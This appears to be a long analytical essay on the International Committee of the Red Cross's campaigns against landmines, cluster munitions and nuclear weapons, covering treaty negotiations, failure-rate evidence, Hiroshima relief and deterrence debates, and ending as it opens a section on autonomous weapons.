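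All of these examples are successes, but some came slowly. A number of states took decades to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The ICRC's own study of customary law, published eight years after Sommaruga spoke, did not list a ban on mines.

### From Vienna to Oslo

Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks of Axworthy's speech. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue an agreement, by 157 votes to none with 10 abstentions. Governments then discussed the text at a series of meetings, each in a different capital or host city:

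- **Vienna, February 1997.** Representatives of 111 governments discussed the content of a treaty, and the ICRC set out what it wanted.
- **Bonn, April 1997.** Delegates from 121 countries discussed verification and did not agree.
- **Brussels, June 1997.** Of the 156 states attending, 97 signed a declaration that supported a comprehensive ban and sent Austria's third draft to a final conference.
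- **Oslo, September 1997.** Governments negotiated and adopted the treaty in less than the three weeks they had set aside.

In Oslo, only states that had supported the Brussels Declaration could vote, and they could settle a point by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. A government therefore had to accept the aim of a total ban before it could help decide the wording, and no government could block the text alone.

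The ICRC attended as an observer, along with the UN, the IFRC, the ICBL and the states that had not endorsed the declaration. It had no vote, so it had to persuade a government to adopt its wording. It began doing this before Oslo, while Austria was still revising the draft. It presented its main points in Vienna, circulated a paper on national laws in Bonn, and sent formal comments on Austria's third draft.

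The ICRC also tried to get more governments to sign. In April 1997 it held a seminar in Harare for the 12 countries of the Southern African Development Community, and it helped prepare regional conferences elsewhere. African states made up about a third of the full participants in Oslo, where they held out for an unambiguous and immediate ban, according to the Acronym Institute. Several were among the countries worst affected by mines, so they had their own reasons to want a ban.

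### What the ICRC asked for on mines

The table relies mainly on Maslen and Herby's account. Other governments or the ICBL supported several of the same proposals.

| What the ICRC wanted | What the Ottawa treaty contains |
|---|---|
| Remove "primarily" from the definition | Removed |
| An independent body to investigate credible reports of mine use | Fact-finding missions that the parties can send |
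| Clearance within ten years, with extensions for states that need them | Ten years, with extensions of up to ten years at a time |
| Aid for victims from states able to give it | Included |
| A duty to help victims among the basic obligations in Article 1 | Not included |
| Few ratifications needed before the treaty took effect | 40 |
| No withdrawal during a war | A withdrawal takes effect only once the war is over |

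Delegations in Vienna were fairly evenly divided over the word "primarily". Austria removed it from its next draft but exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. Sweden and Britain were concerned that the definition no longer matched the CCW's. In Oslo, the United States asked to exempt anti-personnel mines packaged with other weapons. Australia wanted to exempt mines that could harm only combatants, though other delegations doubted that such mines existed. Neither proposal succeeded.

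The exemption for anti-handling devices could have reopened the gap. A very sensitive device might explode when a passer-by brushes against the mine, so the mine would work as an anti-personnel mine. Several states declared that such a mine fell under the ban. In 2002 the ICRC was still arguing to the treaty's parties that a mine built for vehicles is prohibited if it also explodes on contact with a person.

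On verification, the ICRC asked for the strongest system that states would accept but urged them not to delay the ban over it. Some governments wanted detailed inspections like those in arms control treaties. Others thought that a humanitarian treaty needed few checks and that inspections might discourage states from joining. The ICRC pointed out that earlier weapons bans had no verification and that states had largely respected them. Its concession was reasonable for the use of mines, which leaves evidence in the ground and in hospitals, but less so for stockpiles, which a government can hide. The treaty requires states to report on their mines, and the fact-finding missions are meant to settle doubts about compliance.

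The deadline for clearing mines was harder to agree on. Austria had first proposed five years, which was impossible for the worst-affected countries. Its second draft allowed ten years for minefields and set no deadline for mines laid elsewhere. Several states still thought ten years unrealistic, and Britain asked to exempt places such as the Falkland Islands, where the land was worth little and few civilians were at risk. The ICRC objected to an open-ended duty to clear mines "as soon as possible", because it would remove the urgency. It proposed keeping the ten-year deadline but letting states apply for more time. Delegates accepted this and applied the deadline to all mined areas. A state that asks for an extension has to explain its progress to the other parties, which also shows them where help is needed.

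The Brussels Declaration had not mentioned aid to victims. The ICRC asked for a provision requiring states "in a position to do so" to help with care, rehabilitation and mine-awareness programmes, and the treaty includes one. The ICBL added social and economic reintegration. But "in a position to do so" lets each government judge what it can afford, and the ICRC failed to make victim assistance a basic obligation.

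The ICRC also argued that the treaty should take effect quickly, noting that the Geneva Conventions had needed only two ratifications. Austria's first draft required 40, and some states wanted more because they saw a security risk in giving up mines before others did. The number stayed at 40. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999.

### Bomblets in Laos and Kosovo

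A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters small explosive charges called submunitions or bomblets, often hundreds of them, over a wide area. Some do not explode on landing and can kill a farmer or a child years later, as a mine can.

The danger was clear as early as 1943, when German aircraft dropped about 1,000 bomblets on the English port of Grimsby. Almost as many people died after the raid as during it, because they picked up or moved unexploded bomblets. Clearing the town took around 10,000 hours of work. Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, gave this account in the ICRC's *Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007).

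The United States dropped huge numbers of cluster munitions on Laos during the Vietnam War, and the bomblets were still killing people some 40 years later. The ICRC (2008) estimated that between 9 million and 27 million had been left unexploded. The range is wide because it assumes that anywhere from 10% to 30% failed to explode, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

The evidence from Kosovo was more precise. NATO dropped cluster bombs there in 1999, and the ICRC recorded accidents over the following year. Spoerri (2006), in *The need for urgent international action on cluster munitions*, reported that bomblets caused 36% of 492 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance. People hurt by bomblets were nearly five times as likely as mine victims to be under 14. These figures exclude people killed during the attacks.

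The evidence mostly concerned civilians and how often the weapons failed, so the case against cluster munitions relied less on surgeons than the case against mines had, and more on deminers' reports and accident records.

### Six years before a stronger call

At an expert meeting it held in Nyon, Switzerland, in September 2000, the ICRC called on governments to suspend their use of cluster munitions until they had solved the humanitarian problems, and to ban their use in populated areas permanently. One of its reports for the meeting, by Stuart Maslen, recommended fitting bomblets with self-destruct devices. The ICRC, like many others, still thought that better technology might make some cluster munitions acceptable.

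The Nyon meeting led to a CCW protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded weapons after a war. The ICRC kept its position on cluster munitions unchanged for six years. In *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie (2009) explains that the ICRC was under little pressure to go further, because the main campaign groups were asking for much the same thing and the CCW seemed unlikely to negotiate. The UN's disarmament research institute published the history with Norwegian funding. Borrie drew on interviews with ICRC staff and had once worked in the ICRC's arms unit.

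The war in Lebanon in July and August 2006 changed this. Israel used large numbers of cluster munitions in the south, and ICRC delegates found towns and farmland littered with bomblets. Until then, the subject had mainly concerned a unit of about six people in the ICRC's Legal Division. Reports from Lebanon brought in the much larger Department of Operations. On 19 September the director-general asked for a new policy, and the ICRC had one by mid-October.

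Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, presented it on 6 November, the day before a CCW review conference opened. He asked states to:

- stop using inaccurate and unreliable cluster munitions immediately;
- prohibit attacks with cluster munitions on military targets in populated areas;
- destroy their stocks of inaccurate and unreliable types, and not transfer them in the meantime.

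He also called for a new treaty. He said the ICRC did not ask lightly for rules on a single weapon and usually relied on governments to apply the general rules of IHL. In this case, he argued, the human cost was severe and governments applied the general rules inconsistently.

The timing gave the ICRC fresh evidence and a conference at which to present it. But waiting also had a downside, because the evidence from Laos and Kosovo had been available in 2000, and armies used cluster munitions in Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon before the ICRC called for a treaty. An earlier call might have failed in the CCW, but it could have given governments a reason to start work on a treaty outside that forum sooner.

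### Testing the 1% claim

Many governments hoped to solve the problem with reliable bomblets. The best-known example was the Israeli-designed M85, which had a self-destruct device in case it did not explode on landing. Manufacturers and governments claimed that fewer than 1% of M85s failed, and these claims had convinced Norway, among others, to buy such bomblets. Some states wanted the new treaty to allow any cluster munition with a self-destruct device or a failure rate below 1%.

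*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) checked the claim at places in southern Lebanon where Israel had used the weapon. Three sites had enough data for firm conclusions, and 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the bomblets there had failed. Exact rates could not be calculated at other sites, but they were clearly well above 1%. The paper estimated a typical rate of around 10%. To be cautious, it left out cases where a whole container had failed to open properly.

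The self-destruct device did not help with the most basic failure, a bomblet that never arms. An M85 arms itself as it spins through the air, and it must be armed to explode on impact or destroy itself after a delay. It may never arm if it is damaged when it leaves the shell or collides with another bomblet on the way down. How fast it spins depends on the charge used to fire the shell, and bomblets from shells fired with larger charges tended to fail more often.

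Tests missed much of this. Armies usually tested bomblets on hard ground, where they nearly always exploded on impact, so the tests hardly checked the backup device. Combat also involves older ammunition, soft soil, vegetation and human error. King and colleagues concluded that governments had no accurate way to check whether a weapon met a 1% limit, which would make a treaty based on that limit very hard to enforce.

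Some advocates of the M85 cited a figure of 0.06%, but this "hazardous dud rate" counted only bomblets that had armed and still failed to explode. King and colleagues showed that rough handling could arm and then detonate a bomblet that had landed unarmed. A person who finds a bomblet cannot tell whether it has armed.

The three investigators had different interests. King had a small bomb disposal consultancy, Ove Dullum worked for the Norwegian defence ministry's research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and campaigned against cluster munitions. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while it was leading the push for a treaty. But Norway had also bought such bomblets, and the study included Norway's own test data. The results are more convincing because the investigators published their methods and site data, so a government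 that disagreed could check them.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release*, issued with a new edition of the study, estimates that even a true 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 unexploded bomblets from the cluster munitions fired at southern Lebanon in 2006.

### The ICRC's meeting in Montreux

From 18 to 20 April 2007, before the M85 study appeared, the ICRC brought more than 80 government and independent experts to Montreux. It hoped to examine the humanitarian, military, technical and legal questions together, which it thought the CCW had failed to do. The ICRC's report did not attribute comments to any person or country, so officials could speak more freely than in formal negotiations.

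King told the meeting that the 1991 Gulf War was probably the best example of cluster munitions being used successfully, because they had devastated and demoralised Iraqi troops in open desert. But deminers later recorded over 95,000 unexploded bomblets in the American sector of Kuwait alone. King also said that the self-destruct devices used in Lebanon had reduced failures but had not solved the problem.

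The ICRC concluded from the discussions that governments should judge the military value of cluster munitions by their results in past wars as well as by doctrine, and judge technical improvements by how the weapons perform in combat. It also concluded that any new rules should be clear enough for armies to apply.

That October Jakob Kellenberger, the ICRC's president, said that the main users had not presented concrete evidence of military results that outweighed the harm. The ICRC (2008) later wrote that governments would have to prove that improved models would not repeat past problems. The ICRC had commissioned its own study of the military value of mines, but this time it left the burden of proof with the armies, which had records that it lacked.

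### Two sets of negotiations

The CCW's review conference ended in November 2006 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. During the conference, Norway announced that it would invite governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 countries agreed there to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". The talks that followed became known as the Oslo process. China, Israel, Russia and the United States, among others, did not take part.

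This was awkward for the ICRC, which had helped to develop the CCW and did not want to undermine it. But the ICRC had called for a treaty, and some governments were now ready to negotiate one. Peter Herby, who headed the ICRC's arms unit, asked Borrie, "how could we not support it and be involved in it?"

The ICRC decided to take part in both sets of talks without formally favouring either, but in practice it judged them by what they were likely to achieve. In November 2007 the CCW's parties agreed only to "negotiate a proposal" while balancing military and humanitarian considerations. Kellenberger then publicly urged the Oslo governments to finish their treaty in 2008, and said the CCW should also continue its work. According to Borrie, ICRC support made it easier for some governments to justify taking part in the Oslo process.

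The CCW made slow progress on cluster munitions. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, reports that a one-page working definition from January 2008 contained 40 bracketed passages on which states disagreed. The CCW's parties gave up in 2011 without adopting a protocol.

### Drafting the definition

The ICRC asked for a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, a phrase that Human Rights Watch had used first. Louis Maresca, a lawyer in the arms unit, told Borrie that the ICRC could not simply ask technical experts to ban cluster munitions, because nobody had agreed what the term covered and some types caused no humanitarian problem. The adjectives let the ICRC discuss particular weapons with officers and engineers.

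At a meeting of the Oslo process in Vienna in December 2007, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland cited the ICRC's wording to argue that accurate and reliable cluster munitions should stay legal. They belonged to a group, mostly American allies, that wanted to keep some of their weapons. The ICRC replied that it had described what was wrong with cluster munitions, not offered a test for exemptions, and that virtually all the types used so far were inaccurate, unreliable or both. The M85 study came out around the same time, and its presentation in Vienna made the claim of reliability harder to defend.

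Governments completed the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Don MacKay, New Zealand's ambassador, led the talks on the definition and opened them to observers, so the ICRC, UN agencies and campaigners could question each proposed exemption. He often asked King for a technical opinion. Open talks help an organisation without a vote, because governments have to defend their proposals in front of people who know the weapons.

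The final definition covers weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but excludes those that meet all of these conditions:

- the weapon contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and attack a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct device;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

This exempts some German and French-Swedish artillery shells designed to hit individual armoured vehicles. Electronic fuzes run on a battery that starts when the weapon is fired and soon goes flat, so a leftover submunition is less likely to explode when somebody disturbs it. A weapon must meet all the conditions to be exempt, so the M85's self-destruct device is not enough for a government to keep it.

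The result went somewhat further than the ICRC's 2006 wording, because governments banned the weapons as a category and exempted only a narrow group. They also rejected a transition period that would have let armies keep using their existing stocks. On 30 May, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Britain was among them, after Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed in the last days of the conference to give up all its cluster munitions.

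### Fighting alongside states outside the treaty

The main remaining dispute was about joint operations. The treaty forbids its parties to help anyone use cluster munitions, but many of those parties were allied with the United States, through NATO or otherwise, and the United States would not join. A British officer in a joint headquarters might, for example, help to plan an attack in which American aircraft dropped cluster bombs. American allies wanted legal protection for soldiers in this position.

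At a meeting in Wellington in February 2008, Norway, a NATO member, argued that armies already solved such problems in practice and that the treaty needed no broad exception. The ICRC and the Cluster Munition Coalition, the main campaign group, supported some of Norway's arguments. Japan, France, Germany, Canada and others kept pressing for a special provision.

Article 21 allows member states to take part in military operations with countries outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. Members' own forces may not use the weapons, and members must try to discourage others from using them. Britain also wanted a clause letting it host foreign forces that had cluster munitions, because it was legally responsible for American bases on its territory. Many other states saw this as a way around the ban, and Britain accepted a text without it. The coalition tried to narrow Article 21 on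 the last day of negotiations, but Canada refused any further changes.

The Ottawa treaty avoided a provision like this but had the same problem. When Canada ratified the treaty, it declared that its soldiers would not break the ban on assistance by serving in UN operations alongside armies that used mines. Governments also disagreed about whether American mines could pass through NATO countries. Article 21 made the compromise explicit and applied it to every party. This gave soldiers clearer legal protection but weakened the rule against helping others use a banned weapon.

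The ICRC supported the convention anyway. Rejecting it over Article 21 would have meant opposing the destruction of national stockpiles just to prevent cooperation with countries that were not going to join. On both treaties, the ICRC compromised more readily on provisions about ratification, inspection or allies than on the definition of the banned weapon. A state can improve its reporting or clear its land faster after a treaty takes effect, but a loophole in the definition lets it keep the weapon and still claim to comply.

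## Nuclear weapons and the argument that no one could help

The ICRC's case against mines and cluster munitions drew on injuries from many wars, but its first-hand evidence on nuclear weapons comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the United States bombed in August 1945. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. With no new patients to study, the ICRC has argued mainly that nobody could adequately help the survivors of another attack.

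### The delegates in Hiroshima

During the war the ICRC kept a small delegation in Japan to help Allied prisoners. One of its members, Fritz Bilfinger, was the first neutral witness to reach Hiroshima, on 29 August 1945, 23 days after the bombing. *Remembering Hiroshima* (Bugnion, 1995) reprints the telegram he sent to his colleagues the next day.

Bilfinger reported that 80% of the hospitals were destroyed or seriously damaged. He estimated that more than 100,000 wounded people were still in emergency hospitals around the city, with hardly any bandages or medicines. Some patients seemed to recover, then suddenly relapsed and died. He blamed this on the breakdown of their white blood cells, which is an effect of radiation. He asked for an airdrop of supplies and a team of medical investigators.

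Marcel Junod, the Swiss doctor who headed the delegation, took the request to the Allied command. He flew to Hiroshima on 8 September with an American commission of enquiry, a Japanese professor of radiology, and medicines and dressings that the US authorities had donated. In 1995 Bugnion, a senior ICRC official, put the supplies at 12 tonnes, but in a later article he put them at 20 tonnes.

The Japanese Red Cross had already done most of the relief work. Its hospital in Hiroshima was still standing, though the blast had blown out the doors and windows and brought down part of the roof. Teams from neighbouring towns arrived the day after the bombing, and in three weeks 792 staff and volunteers treated about 31,000 patients. The ICRC came too late to add much, but its delegates could tell other countries what they had seen.

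Bilfinger also urged the ICRC to use its influence to have the weapon outlawed (Mizukawa and Akechi, 2021). The two journalists in Hiroshima quote his classified report, in which he wrote that the bomb's effects far surpassed those of poison gas.

### From a cautious circular to the 1950 appeal

On 5 September 1945 the ICRC raised the subject in a circular to the national societies. Later ICRC accounts describe the circular as a call for a ban, including Kellenberger's *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end* (2010) and Bernard's *A price too high* (2015), an editorial in the ICRC's journal.

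The published text does not support that description. ICRC's *Mankind is faced with a problem of supreme gravity* (1945) called it useless even to express an opinion on whether the powers would give up the new weapon. The committee wondered whether they might keep it in reserve "as a supreme safeguard against war", and thought this hope was perhaps not entirely vain. It pointed out that the warring states had not used the chemical and biological weapons they had outlawed in 1925. The idea is close to what governments later called deterrence, in which a state keeps nuclear weapons so that fear of retaliation will stop others from attacking it.

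The ICRC had hardened its position by 1948, when it asked an international Red Cross conference in Stockholm to call for a prohibition. The conference, which included governments as well as Red Cross bodies, agreed unanimously. It asked the powers to renounce atomic weapons and any other weapon they could not aim precisely.

On 5 April 1950 the ICRC took this demand to the governments that had signed the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Atomic weapons and non-directed missiles* (1950) contains most of the arguments it has used since. The ICRC argued that an atomic bomb could not spare hospitals, prisoner-of-war camps or civilians. It also argued that the bomb caused suffering out of proportion to any strategic need, since many victims died of burns after weeks of agony, and that its effects kept rescuers from reaching and treating the wounded. The ICRC warned that the law would be "powerless"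 against destruction on this scale, and asked governments to take all steps towards an agreement on prohibition.

The ICRC wrote that it had to keep apart from all political and military considerations, but its request happened to match what the Soviet Union was asking for in the Cold War. At the conference that adopted the 1949 Conventions, the Soviet delegation had proposed a resolution against atomic, biological and chemical weapons, and the other delegations had ruled it out of order. The United States relied on its atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army.

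### Decades of caution

The ICRC then tried to restrict nuclear weapons through general rules on bombing. *Le Comité international de la Croix-Rouge et les armes nucléaires* (Bugnion, 2005) describes the draft rules the ICRC prepared after a meeting of experts in 1954. Article 14 prohibited weapons whose harmful effects, including the spread of radioactive material, could escape their users' control and endanger civilians. This would have ruled out most uses of nuclear weapons without banning them by name.

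The draft satisfied neither side when the ICRC presented it to a Red Cross conference in New Delhi in 1957. The socialist countries found it unclear and wanted an outright ban. Western delegations said a ban on use would be illusory without general disarmament and effective inspections. The conference asked the ICRC to send the draft to governments to examine. In Bugnion's view, this caused the draft to fail.

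The ICRC's next report, in 1965, was by his account very timid. It returned to the most basic principles, such as the rule against attacking civilians. But that year's Red Cross conference accepted, without opposition, that the general principles of the law of war applied to nuclear weapons. In 1968 the UN General Assembly adopted the conference's list of principles but left out the one on nuclear weapons.

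Between 1974 and 1977 governments negotiated the Additional Protocols, which contain much of today's law on protecting civilians from attack. Some states had agreed to attend only if nuclear weapons were kept off the agenda, and nobody tried to reopen the question. The ICRC needed the military powers at the conference because rules on bombing would achieve little without them. As a result, the conference produced the most detailed rules on protecting civilians without discussing the weapon most dangerous to them.

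During these years the Movement's conferences kept passing resolutions against weapons of mass destruction, the last in 1981. Bugnion writes that the political and strategic stakes went beyond the Red Cross's competence, so it could only express concern and appeal to governments. But the ICRC risked less by speaking about nuclear weapons than about mines, because no army was using nuclear weapons on people its delegates needed to reach. Its caution probably owed more to the Cold War, when almost any position on the bomb put whoever took it in one of the two camps.

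### What the Court decided in 1996

After the Cold War, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court's advisory opinion of 8 July 1996 is the most authoritative statement of the law, although it does not bind states.

The judges found no treaty or customary rule that specifically banned nuclear weapons everywhere. They therefore applied the general rules of IHL, including the two weapons rules, and held that these cover every weapon. The 1974–77 conference had avoided the subject, but the judges held that this made no difference because the basic rules were older than the Protocols and bound all states.

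Applying those rules, the Court found that using nuclear weapons was "scarcely reconcilable" with them and would generally be unlawful. But it could not reach a definitive conclusion about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on these conclusions, which passed on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against them did so because they thought the law already prohibited every use of nuclear weapons.

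Under the opinion, a government that wants to keep nuclear weapons can still argue that it would use them only to survive, or that some uses would comply with the rules. Britain made the second argument when it told the Court that a small weapon used against warships at sea, or against troops in a thinly populated area, might kill few civilians.

On the first point, the ICRC told the General Assembly in October 1996 that IHL applies in all circumstances. This is the stronger legal position, because IHL applies equally to all sides, and nearly every state at war can claim to be fighting for its survival. On the second, the ICRC was more cautious. It relied on the Court's finding that the effects of nuclear weapons cannot be contained in space or time, and said it was difficult to envisage how any use could be compatible with IHL. More recently, it has called lawful use "extremely doubtful".

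Neither phrase is a categorical statement that all use is illegal. The ICRC cannot rule out every case a military lawyer might construct, such as use against a warship on the open sea, and the Court did not either. Such a claim would also have let governments dispute the ICRC's legal reasoning and ignore the rest of its case.

In June 2002, the ICRC's Assembly appealed to states never to use nuclear weapons, whatever their views on the weapons' legality, and to negotiate a complete prohibition. Its reasons included the suffering the weapons cause, the risk of escalation, and the extreme difficulty of helping the victims.

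### Could anyone help?

Robin Coupland, the surgeon behind the ICRC's landmine data, and Dominique Loye, a technical adviser in its arms unit, then examined that last difficulty in more detail for the ICRC. In *Who will assist the victims* (2007), they found it uncertain who would help if a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical attack required an international response. In *International assistance for victims* (2009), they concluded that no international plan was both adequate and safe for the people carrying it out.

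Their reasoning and the evidence from 1945 lead to the ICRC's conclusion in several steps, beginning with the number of casualties. According to the ICRC's *The effects of nuclear weapons on health* (2013), the bombs had killed 100,000 to 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 70,000 in Nagasaki by the end of 1945. A survey by Hiroshima's city council counted another 79,130 injured, 30,524 of them seriously, in a civilian population of about 320,000. Even a well-equipped city could not have treated that many people.

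The explosion also killed or injured most of those who would have treated them:

| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Total | Killed or injured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Nurses | 1,780 | 1,654 | 93% |
| Pharmacists | 140 | 112 | 80% |

The survivors need care that is hard to provide even in peacetime. Many have severe burns. Radiation damage to the gut causes dangerous dehydration, and damage to the bone marrow leads to bleeding and infections. Coupland and Loye wrote that a truly effective response would need hospitals able to offer burn surgery and intensive care. Such hospitals are unlikely to exist where an aid agency would be working. If they do exist, the attack may destroy them, or casualties may fill them immediately.

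Help must therefore come from outside, but rescuers face damaged roads and contaminated ground, and may not know at first what has happened or which areas are dangerous. In Hiroshima, radiation harmed many of the relief workers who arrived in the first hours and days. Agencies have a duty to protect their staff, and many rely on volunteers, whom they cannot order into a contaminated area. Coupland and Loye thought that an aid organisation would probably use its protective equipment mainly to get its own people out, and then help victims at the edge of the zone.

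An aid agency in an ordinary war can recruit local nurses, drivers and stretcher-bearers. To work after a nuclear explosion, they would all need specialist training beforehand, and nobody knows where to train them. An organisation would have to spend huge sums on a capacity it would probably never use and which might not work. Coupland and Loye doubted that donors would pay for it.

No organisation had solved these problems. Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president, said that some countries had a limited ability to respond, but that there was little international capacity and "no realistic, coordinated plan". ICRC (2015) reported that a 2014 survey within the UN system reached a similar conclusion.

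If nobody can treat the victims, the only way to limit the harm is to prevent the explosion. Coupland and Loye called prevention an absolute imperative in 2007.

The argument suits the ICRC because it concerns the ICRC's own work. The ICRC was in effect reporting that it could not do its job, and governments had little basis for contradicting it.

The studies are less direct evidence than the hospital records on mines, because they consist mostly of reasoning about a kind of operation nobody has tried. They also cover radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and describe help after a small chemical attack or a "dirty bomb" as possibly quite feasible. Both articles appeared in the ICRC's journal. The 2009 one carries a note that its views are the authors' own, although Kellenberger presented the results as an ICRC analysis.

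"No one could help" is also too strong if taken literally. The Japanese Red Cross treated 31,000 patients in three weeks, and a rich country hit by one small weapon could bring in doctors from its other cities. The claim is that help would fall far short of the need, which is convincing for an attack on a city and more so for a war that hits many cities at once. The argument matters much less for a single weapon used far from where people live.

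The harm in Japan also continued long after the emergency. According to the ICRC, the two bombs had killed an estimated 340,000 people by 1950. Nearly 70 years after the attacks, between April 2014 and March 2015, two Red Cross hospitals in Hiroshima and Nagasaki treated 11,954 officially recognised survivors. Kellenberger added that survivors risk passing genetic damage to later generations, but this part of the medical case is weak because long-term studies of survivors' children have not found a clear increase in inherited disease.

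### From a speech to a treaty

Kellenberger presented the argument to diplomats in Geneva on 20 April 2010. He said the debate about nuclear weapons must ultimately be about human beings, not only about military doctrine and power politics. He asked states to fulfil their existing duty to negotiate a treaty to prohibit and eliminate the weapons.

That duty comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed states and obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Its other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

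The parties met in New York the month after the speech to review the treaty. In their final document they expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons", for the first time, as Bernard points out. The conference worked by consensus, so the five nuclear powers accepted the sentence too. They took on no new commitments by doing so, but other governments could now quote the sentence to them.

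In November 2011 the Movement's Council of Delegates adopted a resolution on working towards the elimination of nuclear weapons. The Japanese Red Cross helped lead the effort, and two years later the council added a four-year action plan. Unlike the Stockholm conference of 1948, the council does not include governments. That made the resolution easier to pass, but its adoption did not show that any state agreed with it.

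Norway, Mexico and Austria then invited governments to three conferences on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons:

- **Oslo, March 2013.** Participants heard that the immediate casualties and damage would make adequate assistance virtually impossible, according to a Red Cross release published by Scoop.
- **Nayarit, Mexico, February 2014.** The Mexican chair called for a legally binding ban.
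- **Vienna, December 2014.** Austria pledged to work for a prohibition, and more than 100 states later supported what became the Humanitarian Pledge.

Attendance grew from 127 states in Oslo to 158 in Vienna. The five nuclear powers stayed away from Oslo and Nayarit, but the United States and Britain came to Vienna.

In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban. The ICRC took part in the negotiations as an observer. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

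The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires parties to help people harmed by their use or testing. In the preamble, the parties acknowledge the Movement's efforts and the suffering of the survivors in Japan. They also adopt the ICRC's practical argument that nobody can adequately address the consequences of nuclear weapons.

They went further on the law than either the Court or the ICRC. They consider any use of nuclear weapons contrary to IHL, without the word "generally" or an exception for a state's survival.

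### Deterrence

The nuclear-armed states do not dispute that a nuclear explosion would be a catastrophe. The United States, Britain and France responded to the TPNW in July 2017 with a joint statement saying they did not intend ever to join it. They argued that nuclear deterrence had helped keep the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years, and that a ban which ignored the reasons for relying on deterrence would not eliminate a single weapon. Western delegations had made much the same objection to the ICRC's draft rules in 1957.

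Allies that depend on American nuclear protection were in an uncomfortable position, Japan above all. In the Hiroshima newspaper editorial *Hiroshima and the Red Cross*, Kanazaki (2013) complained that the Japanese government had so far refused to join other countries' statements on the inhumanity of nuclear weapons. The government feared that joining would weaken that protection. It joined one such statement in October 2013 but has stayed out of the TPNW.

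The humanitarian argument alone cannot refute the case for deterrence. Supporters of deterrence also want to prevent a nuclear explosion, and they believe fear of the consequences prevents it. If they are right, the ICRC's evidence about burns and ruined hospitals helps explain why deterrence works. Bugnion acknowledged part of this in 2005, when he was the ICRC's director for international law. He wrote that states with nuclear weapons had refrained from using them since 1945 above all because they were certain of retaliation, though he thought the example of Hiroshima had also helped.

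The ICRC replies that deterrence may fail. Bernard argued that 70 years without a nuclear attack do not guarantee another 70, and that the danger grows as more states, and perhaps armed groups, acquire the weapons. One failure would do so much harm that even a low yearly risk is hard to accept. Deterrence also works only if the threat to kill on a vast scale is believable, and the ICRC thinks carrying out that threat would almost certainly be unlawful.

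Nobody can measure how likely deterrence is to fail, or how many wars it has prevented, so neither side can prove its case. For mines, the ICRC could commission a study of 26 conflicts and ask officers to assess its findings. For nuclear weapons, Kellenberger could only cite well-known political and military leaders, whom he did not name, who had concluded that the weapons undermined security. Those leaders had no battlefield record on which to base their conclusion.

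The reply to the argument that a ban changes nothing is less convincing. In its statement to the 2026 NPT review conference, the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement said that the TPNW and the NPT reinforce each other. It also proposed making states more reluctant to use nuclear weapons by publicising the humanitarian consequences, condemning nuclear threats and insisting on respect for IHL. Twenty-two national societies had jointly appealed to their governments along these lines.

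Governments might hesitate longer before using a weapon that most of the world condemns, but it is difficult to test whether condemnation restrains a leader in a crisis. More than five years after the TPNW came into force, the Movement told the conference that the risk of nuclear weapons being used was at its highest since the darkest moments of the Cold War, and that these weapons were becoming more important in military doctrine.

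### The 2026 review

The TPNW's parties held their first review conference at the United Nations from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty had 75 parties by then. Twenty-six countries that had signed but not ratified it attended, along with 46 observers, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. All nine countries that have or are thought to have nuclear weapons stayed away: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

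The parties agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests with offers of money and help. They put off creating an international trust fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land. They called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in security doctrines. They asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase the danger.

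Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. She cited Britain's inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, opened the week before, and France's expansion that week of its compensation law for test victims. The timing is suggestive, but she campaigns for the treaty and offered no other evidence. Both measures concern people harmed by past tests, and neither government has changed its policy on keeping nuclear weapons.

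## How the ICRC argues for limits on autonomous weapons

In arguing against nuclear weapons, the ICRC could cite the effects of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It has no comparable record for autonomous weapons, partly because armies have only recently begun to use many of them, and partly because a surgeon cannot tell from a wound whether a person or a machine chose the target. Its case therefore depends on how the weapons work.

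A person switches on or launches an autonomous weapon, and its sensors collect information about the surroundings. The weapon strikes when that information matches a "target profile", a general description of what to attack, such as the outline and heat of a tank or the signal of an enemy radar. The ICRC (2021) points out that the user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it will be, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

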